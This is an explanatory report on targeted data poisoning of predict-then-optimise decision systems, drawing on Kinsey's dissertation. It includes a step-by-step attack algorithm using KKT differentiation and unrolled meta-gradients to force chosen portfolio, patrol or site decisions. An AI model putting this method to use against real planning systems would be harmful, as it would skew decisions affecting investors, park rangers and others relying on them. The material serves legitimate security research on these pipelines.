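# Targeted data poisoning of models that learn from data and then plan

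## What is a learning-then-planning model, and how can its training data be attacked?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model serves the attacker's goals. Most research on it concerns models that output a prediction or a label, such as a house price or the name of an object in a photograph. But many systems in use pass the prediction to an optimisation routine, which returns a decision such as a portfolio, a patrol schedule or a delivery route. An attacker who can alter such a system's training data may care much more about which decision it returns than about whether its predictions are right.

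Operations researchers usually call this arrangement "predict-then-optimise". *Limitations of Data-Based Decision Making* (Kinsey, 2024), a University of Oregon doctoral dissertation, uses the broader name "data-based decision making" and gives examples. One is PAWS, which park authorities in Uganda and Malaysia have used against poaching. It learns a model of poachers' behaviour from past observations, then computes ranger patrols. Another system predicts the timing and severity of emergencies from weather, season and the road network, and then chooses where to station responders.

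### The pipeline and its notation

Three quantities describe the pipeline. The features u are what the decision maker can observe when the decision falls due. The quantity θ is what the decision really depends on, and it is unknown at that moment, although past records contain it because the outcomes have since come in. The decision is x. A utility function f(x, θ) scores the decision, and the decision maker would like to solve

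maximise f(x, θ) over all x in X,

where X is the set of feasible decisions. Kinsey takes X to be a set of fixed linear constraints, Ax ≤ b, such as a budget that the decision may not exceed.

Since θ is missing, a predictor g with adjustable weights w estimates it as θ̂ = g(u, w). The predictor learns its weights from a training set D of n past pairs (uᵢ, θᵢ). The planner, the part of the system that computes the decision, then solves the maximisation with θ̂ in place of θ.

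In Kinsey's portfolio example, u holds recent prices and rolling statistics computed from them, and θ consists of the next returns p and a matrix Q describing how the stocks' returns move together. The decision x is the share of the money to put into each stock. The utility is pᵀx − λxᵀQx, the expected return minus a risk penalty weighted by λ. Tampering with old price records changes the weights w, which changes θ̂, so the planner returns a different portfolio even though the attacker has not altered the planner itself.

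### Three designs

Kinsey attacks three versions of this system, which differ in what training minimises.

In a two-stage model the designer trains the predictor for accuracy alone and connects the planner afterwards. A typical training loss is the mean squared error,

(1/n) Σᵢ (θᵢ − g(uᵢ, w))².

This expression does not depend on f or X, so training would produce the same predictor regardless of the decision it is later used to make.

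A decision-focused model has the same parts, but the planner runs during training as well. For each training record the system predicts θ̂ᵢ, computes the decision x*(θ̂ᵢ) that would be best if the prediction were true, and scores that decision against the real θᵢ. Training minimises the negative average score,

−(1/n) Σᵢ f(x*(θ̂ᵢ), θᵢ).

The predictor still outputs an estimate of θ, and its unavoidable errors should fall where they harm the decision least. Training this way takes more computation, because every step has to solve an optimisation problem for each record and then work out how the solution would change if the prediction changed.

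The approach dates from the late 2010s. Donti, Amos and Kolter (*Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, 2017) trained predictive models to minimise the loss on the task they served, and reported a 38.6% improvement over a highly optimised conventional algorithm for scheduling electricity generation. Elmachtoub and Grigas (*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, 2017) defined a training loss that measures the decision error a prediction causes. Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (*Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, 2018) extended the idea to discrete problems and found that decisions often improved while predictive accuracy got worse by standard measures.

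Kinsey's remaining design, the simple joint model, has no separate planner. A neural network maps u directly to a decision x̂(u) = g(u, w), and training minimises −(1/n) Σᵢ f(x̂(uᵢ), θᵢ), with a layer that keeps the output inside the constraints. Kinsey also tried training the network to copy precomputed optimal decisions, but this worked less well and overfitted more. Networks are hard to train as optimisers, and Kinsey regards the design as often ineffective in practice. In *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial for operations researchers, Liu (2026) is more favourable to models that output decisions directly, crediting them with strong empirical performance on tasks such as replenishing stock, though their theoretical guarantees depend heavily on the training loss. Kinsey is interested in the simple joint model mainly as a stand-in that takes little compute, on which an attacker might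 prepare poison for one of the other two designs.

### Accurate predictions, poor decisions

Better predictions do not always lead to better decisions, as a small example from Liu shows. A traveller chooses between a route with a fixed cost of 1 and a route whose cost depends on a feature such as the weather. The choice depends only on where the second route's cost crosses 1, which truly happens at a feature value near 1. A least-squares line fits the data well overall but puts the crossing at 4, so travellers who rely on it choose the wrong route for every feature value in between. Another line fits much worse but crosses in the right place and gives nearly optimal decisions.

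The geometry behind this example is central to any attack on a decision. Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, study planners that minimise a linear cost cᵀx, where the cost vector c plays the part of θ. They measure regret, the value lost by acting on the prediction ĉ instead of the truth:

cᵀx*(ĉ) − cᵀx*(c).

The space of possible cost vectors divides into cones, and the best decision is the same everywhere within a cone. If the predicted costs ĉ and the true costs c fall in the same cone, regret is zero, however far apart they are. But if ĉ is close to the edge of its cone, a small change can move it into another cone and change the decision. The size of a prediction error is therefore a poor guide to its consequences unless we also know how close the boundary is.

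Liu's route example also shows how badly the amount of altered data can mislead. Adding 5 to every recorded cost where the feature is below 1 changes the data a great deal by any standard statistical distance, and leaves the optimal rule for choosing a route exactly where it was. (A straight line fitted to the altered records might still shift, so the shape of the predictor matters too.)

A two-stage model can choose the wrong plan even when it predicts averages perfectly. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) proves this for problems in which the planner multiplies predicted quantities that are correlated. Suppose a firm wants to choose the depot that minimises total driving time. Half of all days bring 10 deliveries and half bring 30. From depot A, a delivery takes 10 minutes on quiet days and 30 on busy ones; from depot B, it always takes 22.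 The model correctly predicts an average of 20 deliveries a day and 20 minutes per delivery from A. It multiplies these to get 400 minutes for A, against 440 for B, so it picks A. But A actually averages 500 minutes a day, because its deliveries take longest on the days when there are most of them, so B is the better choice. The paper also constructs cases in which the loss from this mistake, relative to decision-focused training, has no upper bound.

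They also show that the older, two-stage model is optimal in their setting when the planner's coefficients depend linearly on the predicted quantities. Liu adds that if the predictor's model family contains the true relationship, training for accuracy can learn it from less data, because the decision loss discards much of the information in each record. Neither design is better in every case, so an attacker may encounter either.

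### Poisoning, test-time attacks and the attacker's aim

Poisoning happens before or during training. In a test-time attack, or evasion attack, the attacker changes the features of a particular case when the system makes its decision, without changing the training data or the weights. Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, designed such attacks for ten decision-focused methods and a two-stage baseline. Each attack shifts a trained model's input by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises either the prediction error or the regret. An evasion attacker must act at decision time and affects the cases whose inputs it reaches. Poisoning requires no access at that point, and because it changes the weights, it may also affect decisions the attacker did not target. Backdoor attacks combine the two by training a hidden response into the model and later activating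 it with a trigger in the input.

Some attackers only want to learn how a system works. Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu (2026) show in *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* that, under certain conditions, someone who submits queries and sees only the resulting decisions can recover a linear prediction model up to a positive scale factor. Model extraction is a different threat from poisoning, although a poisoner could benefit from the recovered model.

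Attackers also differ in their goals. The oldest goal is general damage, which means making the model worse overall. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls such attacks indiscriminate and separates them from targeted ones. For a planner, general damage would mean lower average utility across all its decisions.

An attacker may have the narrower aim of causing a bad outcome in one chosen case. The attacker picks a future situation with features u_target and true outcome θ_target, and tries to minimize the utility of the model's decision there. For example, a rival might want a fund to lose money on one particular day, regardless of which portfolio causes the loss.

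The attacker may instead want a specific decision, such as the fund buying a given stock or the patrol leaving a given valley uncovered. This report calls that the target decision. Kinsey's formulation of the attack allows this aim as well as the first two. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studies a similar attack, in which the attacker adds as few records as possible to a set of human preference judgements so that a system trained on them adopts a policy (a rule for choosing actions) close to one the attacker specified.

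Forcing the planner to choose a particular decision x is usually the attacker's hardest goal. Poison that is only meant to cause harm can push the prediction anywhere outside the region that gives the right decision, whereas poison meant to produce x has to push it into the region where x is optimal. For some decisions, that region barely exists. A planner with a linear objective returns a corner of the feasible set unless there are ties, so no prediction will reliably produce a plan that lies between corners.

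### Who could alter the data, and what they could change

Learning-then-planning systems often get their data from people the decision maker does not control, such as volunteer contributors. Kinsey describes the bird-watching application eBird, for which researchers modeled volunteers' preferences and used the model to set rewards for visiting neglected areas. A volunteer who wanted to influence those rewards would control both the features and the outcomes in their own records, but not anyone else's records.

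A data vendor has wider reach because it could change a price history throughout. Each changed price affects the features, the returns used as training labels and the covariance matrix. In the portfolio experiments, Kinsey alters raw prices because the features are computed from them, so attacking the features separately would make no sense.

The adversary whom the system is trying to predict can also interfere with the training data. For example, a park service learns about poachers from observations of what they do. Poachers can mislead it by behaving differently while it collects data, without breaking into a database. Every record would be accurate, so a check for false entries would not detect the deception. In the security setting that Kinsey studies, such a deceiver can make only a limited number of attacks and cannot change other attackers' behavior.

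In Kinsey's main formulation, the attacker can instead shift the feature vector of every training record by a small amount εᵢ, within fixed lower and upper bounds, but cannot change the labels θᵢ. Kinsey, Wong and colleagues note that the same method extends to labels by adding a second set of perturbations, in *An Exploration of Poisoning Attacks on Data-Based Decision Making* (2022), the conference paper from which this part of the dissertation comes. Zhang and colleagues study the opposite case, in which a minority of records have wrong labels and the features are intact. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from recorded rewards for past actions, whoever reports the rewards can manipulate the training data in a similar way.

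These powers do not fully match the examples that motivate them. Kinsey, Wong and colleagues introduce the threat as an adversary who influences a model of the adversary's own behaviour. But being able to change every record slightly fits a vendor or an intruder better than a poacher, who controls a few records completely.

### The question behind Kinsey's dissertation

Earlier poisoning research mostly measured success by the effect on predictions. For instance, *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) systematically studied attacks meant to manipulate the results of linear regression models, using data from health care, loan assessment and real estate. Such work shows that poison can change θ̂, but not how that change affects the decision x. A large prediction error may leave x unchanged if θ̂ stays inside the same cone, while a small error may change x if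 θ̂ was close to a boundary. Prediction error is even less closely tied to decisions in a decision-focused model, because its designers have already given up some accuracy where it doesn't improve the decision.

Kinsey's earlier survey, *An Exploration of Decision Making Models in the Face of Untrusted Data*, called adversarial research on these systems "almost non-existent". Kinsey, Wong and colleagues describe their paper as, to their knowledge, the first on poisoning them. That claim should be read narrowly, because game theorists had already studied attackers who mislead a defender during data collection, which Kinsey's survey likens to poisoning. Earlier work lacked an attack that applied to predict-then-optimise systems in general and was optimised for its effect on the final decision.

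The dissertation's first research question is whether it is "feasible to attack data-based decision making models directly". Kinsey calls such an attack "end-to-end", and in this report too the phrase means that the attacker computes the poison through both the learning and the planning step. Elsewhere the phrase has other meanings. In research on poisoned image classifiers, it often means that the victim trains its whole network from scratch on the poisoned data, instead of adjusting the last layer of an existing one. Cameron and colleagues use it for decision-focused training, with no attacker involved. An attack can fit more than one of these meanings. For example, Kinsey's attack on the two-stage model computes the poison through to the decision and also retrains the victim from scratch at every round.

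Kinsey tried three ways to prepare the poison. The first targets the decision-focused model directly. The other two target a two-stage model or the simple joint model, where the calculation is easier, and then test whether the poison also works against the decision-focused model.

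## How is an attack on the final decision written as an optimisation problem?

Kinsey starts from the two-stage model, where the attack is easiest to write down. The attacker's target is a future case (u_target, θ_target), and εᵢ is the small shift in the features of training record i. Kinsey writes the attacker's task as a chain of problems, each of which depends on the one below it:

minimise L_adv(x*, θ_target) over the perturbations ε,

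where x* maximises f(x, g(u_target, w*)) over all x in X,

where w* minimises the training loss L(D_poison, w) over all w,

where D_poison = {(u₁ + ε₁, θ₁), …, (uₙ + εₙ, θₙ)},

and lbᵢ ≤ εᵢ ≤ ubᵢ for every record i.

The attacker's perturbations ε produce the poisoned data set, training on it gives the weights w*, and the planner turns the trained model's prediction into the decision x*. The function L_adv scores that decision, and a lower score is better for the attacker. The attacker controls only ε, and the victim solves the training and planning problems as usual, so the attacker has to predict how each possible ε would change w* and x*.

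Poisoning an ordinary regression model involves one fewer optimisation problem, because there is no planner. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), for example, the attacker's outer problem is to alter the recorded outcomes so that the retrained model has the largest possible loss on a clean validation set, and the learner's inner problem is to fit the model to the altered data. Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, note that researchers use this two-level form when the attacker's and learner's losses are not opposites. The same is true here, because the learner minimises its training loss while the attacker targets the planner's decision.

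### What the attacker minimises

If the attacker wants to lower the victim's utility in the target case, the loss is

L_adv = f(x*, θ_target).

The planner chooses x* using its prediction, but this loss measures x* against the truth. Minimising the loss is the same as maximising regret, because the poison does not change the best value available in the target case.

Kinsey also mentions forcing a particular decision, without writing out a loss for it. If x_adv is the target decision, a natural choice is the squared distance

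L_adv = ‖x* − x_adv‖².

Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in a survey also called *Decision-Focused Learning*, describe a harmless use of the same kind of expression. A designer can use it to train a system on records of good decisions when nobody recorded the underlying parameters. If the possible decisions are separate options with no useful distance between them, the attacker can instead score a match as 0 and anything else as 1.

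The two losses require the attacker to know different things. The first contains θ_target, so an attacker who wants a fund to lose money on a given day has to know or guess that day's returns. The second does not contain θ_target, so an attacker who only wants the fund to buy a certain stock does not need to know how the stock will perform.

To attack several cases at once, Kinsey adds up their losses. The same set of poisoned records then has to work for every case, and perturbations that help the attack on one case may hinder it on another.

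The formulation does not specify which decision the planner takes when two tie for best. "Optimistic" in the title of the 2026 paper is a technical term for assuming that ties are broken in the outer party's favour. Elmachtoub and Grigas make the opposite assumption for the victim and define regret by the worst of the tied decisions, while Farhat assumes that the planner has a fixed rule for breaking ties. The choice can matter a great deal because, as Farhat points out, a model that predicts zero for every cost makes all decisions tie, so its decisions can count as optimal although they are meaningless. An attacker who assumed favourable ties could likewise drive all predictions to zero and claim to have forced any decision.

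### The attack budget

The limits lbᵢ and ubᵢ make up the attack budget. The lower limit is negative and the upper one is positive, so they form a box around each record. The attacker can change every record up to its limits at the same time. Setting both limits to zero for some records would describe an attacker who cannot change those records.

*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* instead sets a single budget c for changes to the whole data set, so the attacker can use most of it on a few influential records. This would suit an attacker who pays for each change, whereas a box suits one who must keep every record looking normal.

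Whether a change looks normal depends on more than its size. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) attack a model that forecasts electricity prices. After computing their perturbations, they remove any solar generation at night and any negative wind or load values, because a person looking at the data would notice them.

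The attacker can also make the target decision a requirement and minimise the amount of change to the data. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* does this for a target policy. The fixed-budget version always has a solution, even if the attack achieves little, but the minimum-change version may have none because there may be no data set that leads the learner to the target. For one of the learners in that paper, the attack is feasible only if the target policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation.

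### A choice between two sites

A small example can be solved by hand. A company must choose between two sites. Site 2 is worth a known 5. The company predicts the value of site 1 as w times a feature u, and it has three past records (u, θ): (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). It fits w by least squares through the origin, which gives

w = Σ uᵢθᵢ / Σ uᵢ² = 28/14 = 2.

The case to decide has u = 3. The model correctly predicts 6 for site 1, and the company chooses site 1.

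Now suppose that an attacker adds the same amount ε to all three training features and leaves the outcomes alone. Each outcome now appears next to a larger feature, so the fitted slope falls. The prediction for the new case, whose own feature is still 3, becomes

3 × (28 + 12ε) / (14 + 12ε + 3ε²).

| Added to each training feature | Predicted value of site 1 | Choice if site 2 is worth 5 | Choice if site 2 is worth 5.9 |
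|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | site 1 | site 1 |
| 0.1 | 5.75 | site 1 | site 2, regret 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 5.10 | site 1 | site 2, regret 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.92 | site 2, regret 1 | site 2, regret 0.1 |

When site 2 is worth 5, adding 0.4 lowers the prediction by 0.9 but does not change the choice. Adding another 0.1 lowers the prediction by less than 0.2 more, which is enough to change the choice. The threshold is about 0.454. No attack on the features can change the choice with a smaller box, because within a box of this size the prediction is lowest when every feature is at its upper limit.

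With a total budget, the attacker would do better to change only the third record, which has the most influence on the slope. Moving its feature by 0.86 is enough to flip the choice, while the uniform attack needs a total movement of 1.36. A total budget of 1 is therefore enough for the single-record attack but not for the uniform one.

### The decision margin

The two thresholds in the table differ because the company's original choice was much closer in one case than in the other. The decision margin is the difference in value between the best decision and the next best. On clean data it is 1 when site 2 is worth 5, and 0.1 when site 2 is worth 5.9. Poison that moves the predicted value of site 1 by less than the margin cannot change the choice.

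With many possible decisions, the same reasoning gives a bound. Suppose the utility is linear, θᵀx, and that at the clean prediction θ̂ the chosen decision x* beats some alternative x′ by a margin m. For x′ to win, the poisoned prediction θ̂′ has to cancel that lead, which requires

‖θ̂ − θ̂′‖ ≥ m / ‖x* − x′‖.

The smallest value of the right-hand side over all alternatives is the distance from the prediction to the nearest tie. *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (Liu, Grigas and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "distance to degeneracy". The paper uses it to decide which cases are worth paying to label, because more information is most useful where a small change in the prediction could change the decision. An attacker who can choose the target case would look for the same cases.

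When the clean model is right, the margin equals the victim's regret if the attacker forces the runner-up. A narrow margin therefore makes a flip easy but does the victim little harm, and a more harmful flip needs a larger change in the prediction. This gives a correct model some protection against attackers who want to do harm in a single case.

The protection disappears if the clean model is wrong. Suppose that in the new case site 2 is worth 5.9 and site 1 is worth 9, but the model still predicts 6 for site 1. Adding just 0.04 to the training features flips the choice, and the company loses 3.1. The predicted margin determines how hard it is to flip the choice, but the loss depends on the true values. An attacker who knows more than the victim about the target case can look for decisions where the predicted margin is small but the true difference is large.

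The victim's regret is also a poor measure of the attacker's gain. The owner of site 2 gets the sale whether the company loses 1 or 0.1 by buying there, so the owner would be happy with a close decision that is easy to flip.

### What changes for the other two designs

For a decision-focused model, the attacker's loss and the final planning step stay the same, but the training problem becomes

w* minimises −(1/n) Σᵢ f(x*(θ̂ᵢ), θᵢ),

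where θ̂ᵢ = g(uᵢ + εᵢ, w), and x*(θ̂ᵢ) maximises f(x, θ̂ᵢ) over all x in X.

As in any decision-focused training, each record requires solving a planning problem on every pass through the data. With 250 records and 100 passes, evaluating a single candidate ε requires solving 25,000 planning problems during training, while a two-stage model requires none. The attacker also needs to know how all those solutions change with the poison, which is why Kinsey expects this version to be much harder to solve.

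The two-site example shows another difference. Suppose site 2 was also worth 5 in each of the three past records. Site 2 was then the right choice in the first two records, and site 1 in the third. The model chooses site 1 whenever wu exceeds 5, so the weight w affects its decisions only through the cutoff 5/w, the value of the feature u at which it switches sites. On clean data, any cutoff between 2 and 3 gives perfect decisions, so the loss is the same for all of them.

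If the attacker adds 0.5 to every training feature, any cutoff between 2.5 and 3.5 is perfect. The new case, at u = 3, is in the middle of that range. A model with a cutoff of 2.8 still chooses site 1, and one with a cutoff of 3.2 chooses site 2, although both have the same training loss. The attacker's success therefore depends on where training stops. The flip becomes certain only when the attacker adds slightly more than 1, so that every perfect cutoff lies above 3. Under the optimistic convention, any positive shift would count as a success, because it makes some cutoffs above 3 perfect. The two-stage model has a single threshold, 0.454, because least squares picks out one slope.

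In practice the ambiguity is smaller. As Mandi, Kotary and colleagues explain, when the planner is linear, designers usually train on a smoothed version of the decision loss, and smoothing can favour one cutoff over another. But the attacker then has to know which smoothing the victim used.

The simple joint model has the shortest chain, because the network's output is the decision:

x* = g(u_target, w*),

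where w* minimises −(1/n) Σᵢ f(g(uᵢ + εᵢ, w), θᵢ).

Neither line contains a planner, so only the attacker's problem and the training problem remain. In the two-site example, such a network would learn where to switch sites without estimating the value of site 1, and it could learn the same range of cutoffs.

None of the three versions is easy to solve exactly. Kinsey searches for good perturbations by gradient descent. Some related problems are much easier to solve. For example, when an attacker poisons the rewards from which a planning agent learns, the attacker's problem can become convex.

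### Why prediction error is a poor guide

An attack has to cause some prediction error, since a perfect prediction leads to the best decision, but the error has to be in the right direction. An attacker who ignored the planner and simply maximised prediction error would have a much easier problem to solve, but might not produce such an error.

In the two-site example, an attacker who can move each feature by up to 0.5 gets the largest error by subtracting 0.5 from all of them. This raises the slope to 2.51 and the prediction to 7.54, an error of 1.54, compared with 1.08 from adding 0.5. But the larger error doesn't help the attacker change the decision, because it makes site 1 look even better than before.

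Mandi, Kotary and colleagues give a similar example in which a planner can take one of two items, whose true values are 2.5 and 3. Predicting 1.5 and 3 leads to the right choice, and predicting 2.5 and 2 leads to the wrong one, although the squared error is 1 in both cases. Regret also jumps when the prediction crosses a boundary where the planner's choice changes. *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (El Balghiti, 2019) describes regret as neither convex nor continuous in the prediction.

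Experiments with test-time attacks support this. Kortmann and Cramer studied factories that schedule production for the hours when they expect electricity to be cheap. One of their attacks pushed the price forecast away from its original values in any direction. Another pushed it towards a mirror image of the day's price curve, with swings three times as large, so that expensive hours would look cheap. The harm depended on the direction of the perturbations as well as their size. For example, a forecast that is too high by the same amount in every hour may have a large error, but a factory that needs a fixed amount of electricity would still run at the same times.

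When Kortmann and Cramer kept the perturbations small enough to be hard to notice, flexible scheduling retained about 90% of its financial advantage over running at a constant rate. But even the mirror attack targeted a forecast and did not account for how the schedule would respond. An attack computed through the scheduler might do more damage, and they recommend that future studies include the scheduler's sensitivities.

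Farhat compared attacks on prediction error with attacks on regret. On a knapsack problem, in which the planner selects the most valuable items that fit within a capacity, the models with the lowest regret before any attack were the most robust to attacks on prediction error but the least robust to attacks on regret, so a designer who tested only the first kind would have picked the wrong model as the safest. This reversal did not appear on the portfolio and shortest-path problems, where the models' predictions were accurate and their decisions held up well against both attacks. Farhat computed each regret attack with the approximation that the model had used in training, so some of the differences between models may reflect how useful that approximation was to the attacker.

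Prediction error is a better guide when the planner responds smoothly. Kinsey's synthetic problems have the utility θᵀx − ½xᵀQx, where Q is a diagonal matrix of positive penalties. If no constraint gets in the way, the best decision is Q⁻¹θ̂, which shifts a little with every change in the prediction, and the regret works out as

½ (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (θ̂ − θ).

This is a squared prediction error that gives more weight to the quantities with small penalties. There is no threshold, so any increase in the weighted error lowers utility. This equivalence no longer holds when the decision is constrained, because once the decision reaches a limit, a further change in the prediction may not move it.

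## How are the poisoned data computed?

Kinsey computes the poison by projected gradient descent. The attacker starts with small random perturbations ε, calculates how a slight change in each would affect the attack loss L_adv, and moves them all a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If a perturbation leaves its permitted range, the attacker moves it back to the nearest limit (the "projection"). The attacker repeats these updates until the loss stops improving or a set number of rounds has passed.

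The hard part is finding the direction, because ε affects L_adv only through training and planning. For a two-stage model, the chain rule splits the gradient into four factors:

dL_adv/dε = (dL_adv/dx*) · (dx*/dθ̂) · (dθ̂/dw*) · (dw*/dε).

The last factor, dw*/dε, is the change in the trained weights when the training data change. The factor dθ̂/dw* is the change in the prediction for the target case when the weights change, and dx*/dθ̂ is the change in the planner's decision when the prediction changes. The remaining factor, dL_adv/dx*, is the change in the attacker's loss when the decision changes. If the loss is the squared distance between x* and the attacker's target decision x_adv, this factor is 2(x* − x_adv).

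The attack loss is an explicit formula, so its derivative is easy to compute, and dθ̂/dw* comes from backpropagation, the routine that every neural-network library uses for training. But there is usually no formula that gives the trained weights from the data, or the best decision from the prediction. For the planner, Kinsey uses implicit differentiation, which finds how an optimum changes by differentiating the conditions it must satisfy. For training, Kinsey differentiates the training steps.

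### How the decision responds to the prediction

The planner maximises f(x, θ̂) subject to Ax ≤ b. If f is concave in x, meaning that it curves downwards, a decision is optimal when it satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions:

∇ₓf(x, θ̂) − Aᵀλ = 0,

λⱼ(Ax − b)ⱼ = 0 for every constraint j,

Ax ≤ b and λ ≥ 0.

Each multiplier λⱼ is the utility the planner would gain per unit if constraint j were relaxed. The second line requires every constraint either to hold with equality or to have a multiplier of zero.

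Now let the prediction change by a small amount dθ̂. The decision and the prices have to change so that the two equations still hold. Write F for the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to x, and C for the derivative of ∇ₓf with respect to θ̂. Differentiating both equations gives

−F dx + Aᵀdλ = C dθ̂,

diag(λ)A dx + diag(Ax − b) dλ = 0.

These equations are linear in dx and dλ, so a computer can solve them directly. If a constraint has slack, the second equation gives dλⱼ = 0, and the constraint drops out. If a constraint binds and its multiplier λⱼ is positive, the same equation gives Aⱼ dx = 0, so the decision can only move along that constraint.

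Kinsey's printed version of this system has +F where the derivation gives −F, which reverses the sign of dx. For the utility θᵀx − ½xᵀQx with no binding constraint, the correct result is dx = Q⁻¹dθ̂, so the planner chooses more of an option when its predicted value rises. The printed equation gives −Q⁻¹dθ̂, and an attacker who used it would push the data the wrong way. The equation is also wrong if f is read as a cost to be minimised, because +F is then correct but the right-hand side needs a minus sign, as in the derivation for a cost-minimising planner in *From Accounting to Coordination* (2026), a paper on scheduling data centres. The error may not have affected Kinsey's experiments, which used an existing software package, Qpth, to compute this derivative.

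Qpth uses the method from *OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017), which treats a quadratic optimisation problem as a neural network layer and differentiates its KKT conditions, including those for inequality constraints. The attacker needs only the product of dL_adv/dx* and the matrix dx*/dθ̂, which can be found by solving one linear system. The computation still grows quickly with the number of decision variables. According to *Efficient differentiable quadratic programming layers* (2021), embedding an OptNet layer in a larger network can become computationally intractable above about 100 variables. For comparison, Kinsey's portfolio problem has 50 stocks.

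### A planner with two options

Suppose a planner divides a budget between two options. Its utility is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ − ½(x₁² + x₂²), so Q is the identity matrix, and x₁ + x₂ may not exceed 1. When the budget binds, the first KKT condition gives x₁ = θ₁ − λ and x₂ = θ₂ − λ. The shares must add up to 1, so λ = (θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)/2 and

x₁ = (θ₁ − θ₂ + 1)/2.

With predictions of 0.8 and 0.6, the planner puts 0.6 into the first option and 0.4 into the second. Adding 0.1 to both predictions leaves this split unchanged and only raises the Lagrange multiplier on the budget constraint from 0.2 to 0.3. Adding 0.1 to the first prediction alone moves the split to 0.65 and 0.35. To change the split, an attacker therefore has to change the difference between the predictions. The derivative dx*/dθ̂ accounts for this, since x₁ rises by half of any increase in θ₁ and falls by half of any increase in θ₂.

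The derivative only describes the effect of small changes in the predictions. If the shares also can't be negative, the planner puts everything into the first option once θ₁ exceeds θ₂ by more than 1. A small change in the predictions then has no effect on the decision, so the derivative is zero and the attacker can't use it to choose which way to push the predictions. A large enough change would still alter the decision.

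### Why linear planners give no direction

This problem arises almost everywhere when the planner's objective is linear, θ̂ᵀx. The decision stays at one corner of the feasible set until the prediction reaches a tie between corners, so the derivative is zero except at ties, where it is undefined. In the earlier example of a company choosing between two sites, gradient descent would therefore leave the training data unchanged, even though adding 0.5 to every feature changes the choice.

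Adding a quadratic term makes the decision respond gradually. Let the company split its investment between the sites, with shares x₁ and 1 − x₁, and subtract (γ/2)(x₁² + (1 − x₁)²) from its utility. Its best share in site 1 is then

x₁ = ½ + (θ₁ − θ₂)/(2γ),

cut off at 0 and 1. With γ = 2 and predicted values of 6 and 5, the share is 0.75 and has a slope of 0.25, so the attacker can see that lowering the prediction for site 1 helps. With γ = 0.5 the share is already cut off at 1, and the slope is zero again. A small γ keeps the smoothed planner close to the real one but leaves large flat regions, while a large γ gives a useful gradient for a planner that behaves differently. An attacker who smooths a linear planner therefore has to test the finished poison on the original.

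*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports a similar difficulty on the learning side. Koh and colleagues attacked classifiers trained with the hinge loss, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere because the loss is made of straight segments. Their gradients poorly indicated where to move the poisoned points, and the attack easily got stuck until they replaced the loss with a smooth approximation. Kinsey's problems avoid the most severe form of this difficulty because the synthetic utility and the portfolio utility both contain a quadratic term.

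### How the weights respond to the data

Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so satisfying the optimality conditions does not guarantee the best weights. Kinsey assumes instead that the victim trains by gradient descent and follows the poison through every step. If G is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights and δ is the learning rate, one step is

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ − δ G(wₜ₋₁, ε).

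Both arguments of G depend on the poison, so differentiating gives

dwₜ/dε = (I − δH) dwₜ₋₁/dε − δ ∂G/∂ε,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at wₜ₋₁. The last term is the effect of the poisoned data on the current step. The term before it carries forward what the poison did in earlier steps. The starting weights do not depend on the data, so the derivative begins at zero. After T steps the attacker uses dw_T/dε as an approximation to dw*/dε. Researchers call this "unrolling" the training run, and the resulting derivative is the meta-gradient.

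A model with one weight, w, and one training record, (u, θ) = (1, 2), illustrates the whole chain. The model predicts wu, and training minimises the squared error (2 − wu)². The fully trained weight is 2/u, so at u = 1 it is 2 and changes at a rate of −2 as u increases. This model supplies θ₁ to the planner with two options, in a target case whose feature is 0.4. It predicts 0.8, and if θ₂ is known to be 0.6, the planner puts 0.6 into the first option. An attacker who wants to reduce that share sets L_adv = x₁. The four factors are 1, ½, 0.4 and −2, and their product is −0.4. Raising the training feature by 0.01 should therefore cut the share by about 0.004, and recalculating from scratch gives 0.00396.

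### Algorithm 1, step by step

Kinsey's Algorithm 1 combines these derivatives into an attack on the two-stage model.

1. The attacker draws random starting values for all the perturbations.
2. The attacker trains the predictor on the poisoned data from random initial weights for T gradient steps, updating dwₜ/dε at each step.
3. The attacker repeats this training several times from new random weights, and keeps the weights and derivative from the run with the lowest training loss.
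4. Using those weights, the attacker predicts θ̂ for the target case, solves the planning problem and computes dx*/dθ̂ from the KKT conditions.
5. The attacker multiplies the factors together, takes a step against the gradient and returns each εᵢ to the range between lbᵢ and ubᵢ.
6. The attacker goes back to step 2 with the new perturbations, until they reach a local optimum or the rounds run out.

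Step 3 uses restarts because the attack problem defines w* as the weights with the lowest training loss, and a single run of gradient descent may end at weights with a higher loss. Picking the best of several runs comes closer to the definition. It may not come closer to the weights of the victim, who might train only once and from a different start. In the experiments, Kinsey trained only one learner for each update of the poison and used a software library called Higher to compute the meta-gradient.

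The algorithm solves only one planning problem per round, so for a two-stage model nearly all the computation is training. An attack with 5 restarts of 100 rounds, each with 1,000 training steps, would need 500,000 training steps, and each step also has a derivative to update. The result is only a local optimum, so a different random start may produce different poisoned data.

### The cost of remembering a training run

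Algorithm 1 as written updates the derivative alongside the weights, which is called forward mode. The derivative is a matrix with one row for each weight and one column for each number the attacker can change. With 1,000 weights and 250 records of 10 features each, the matrix has 2.5 million entries, and the attacker must update them all at every training step.

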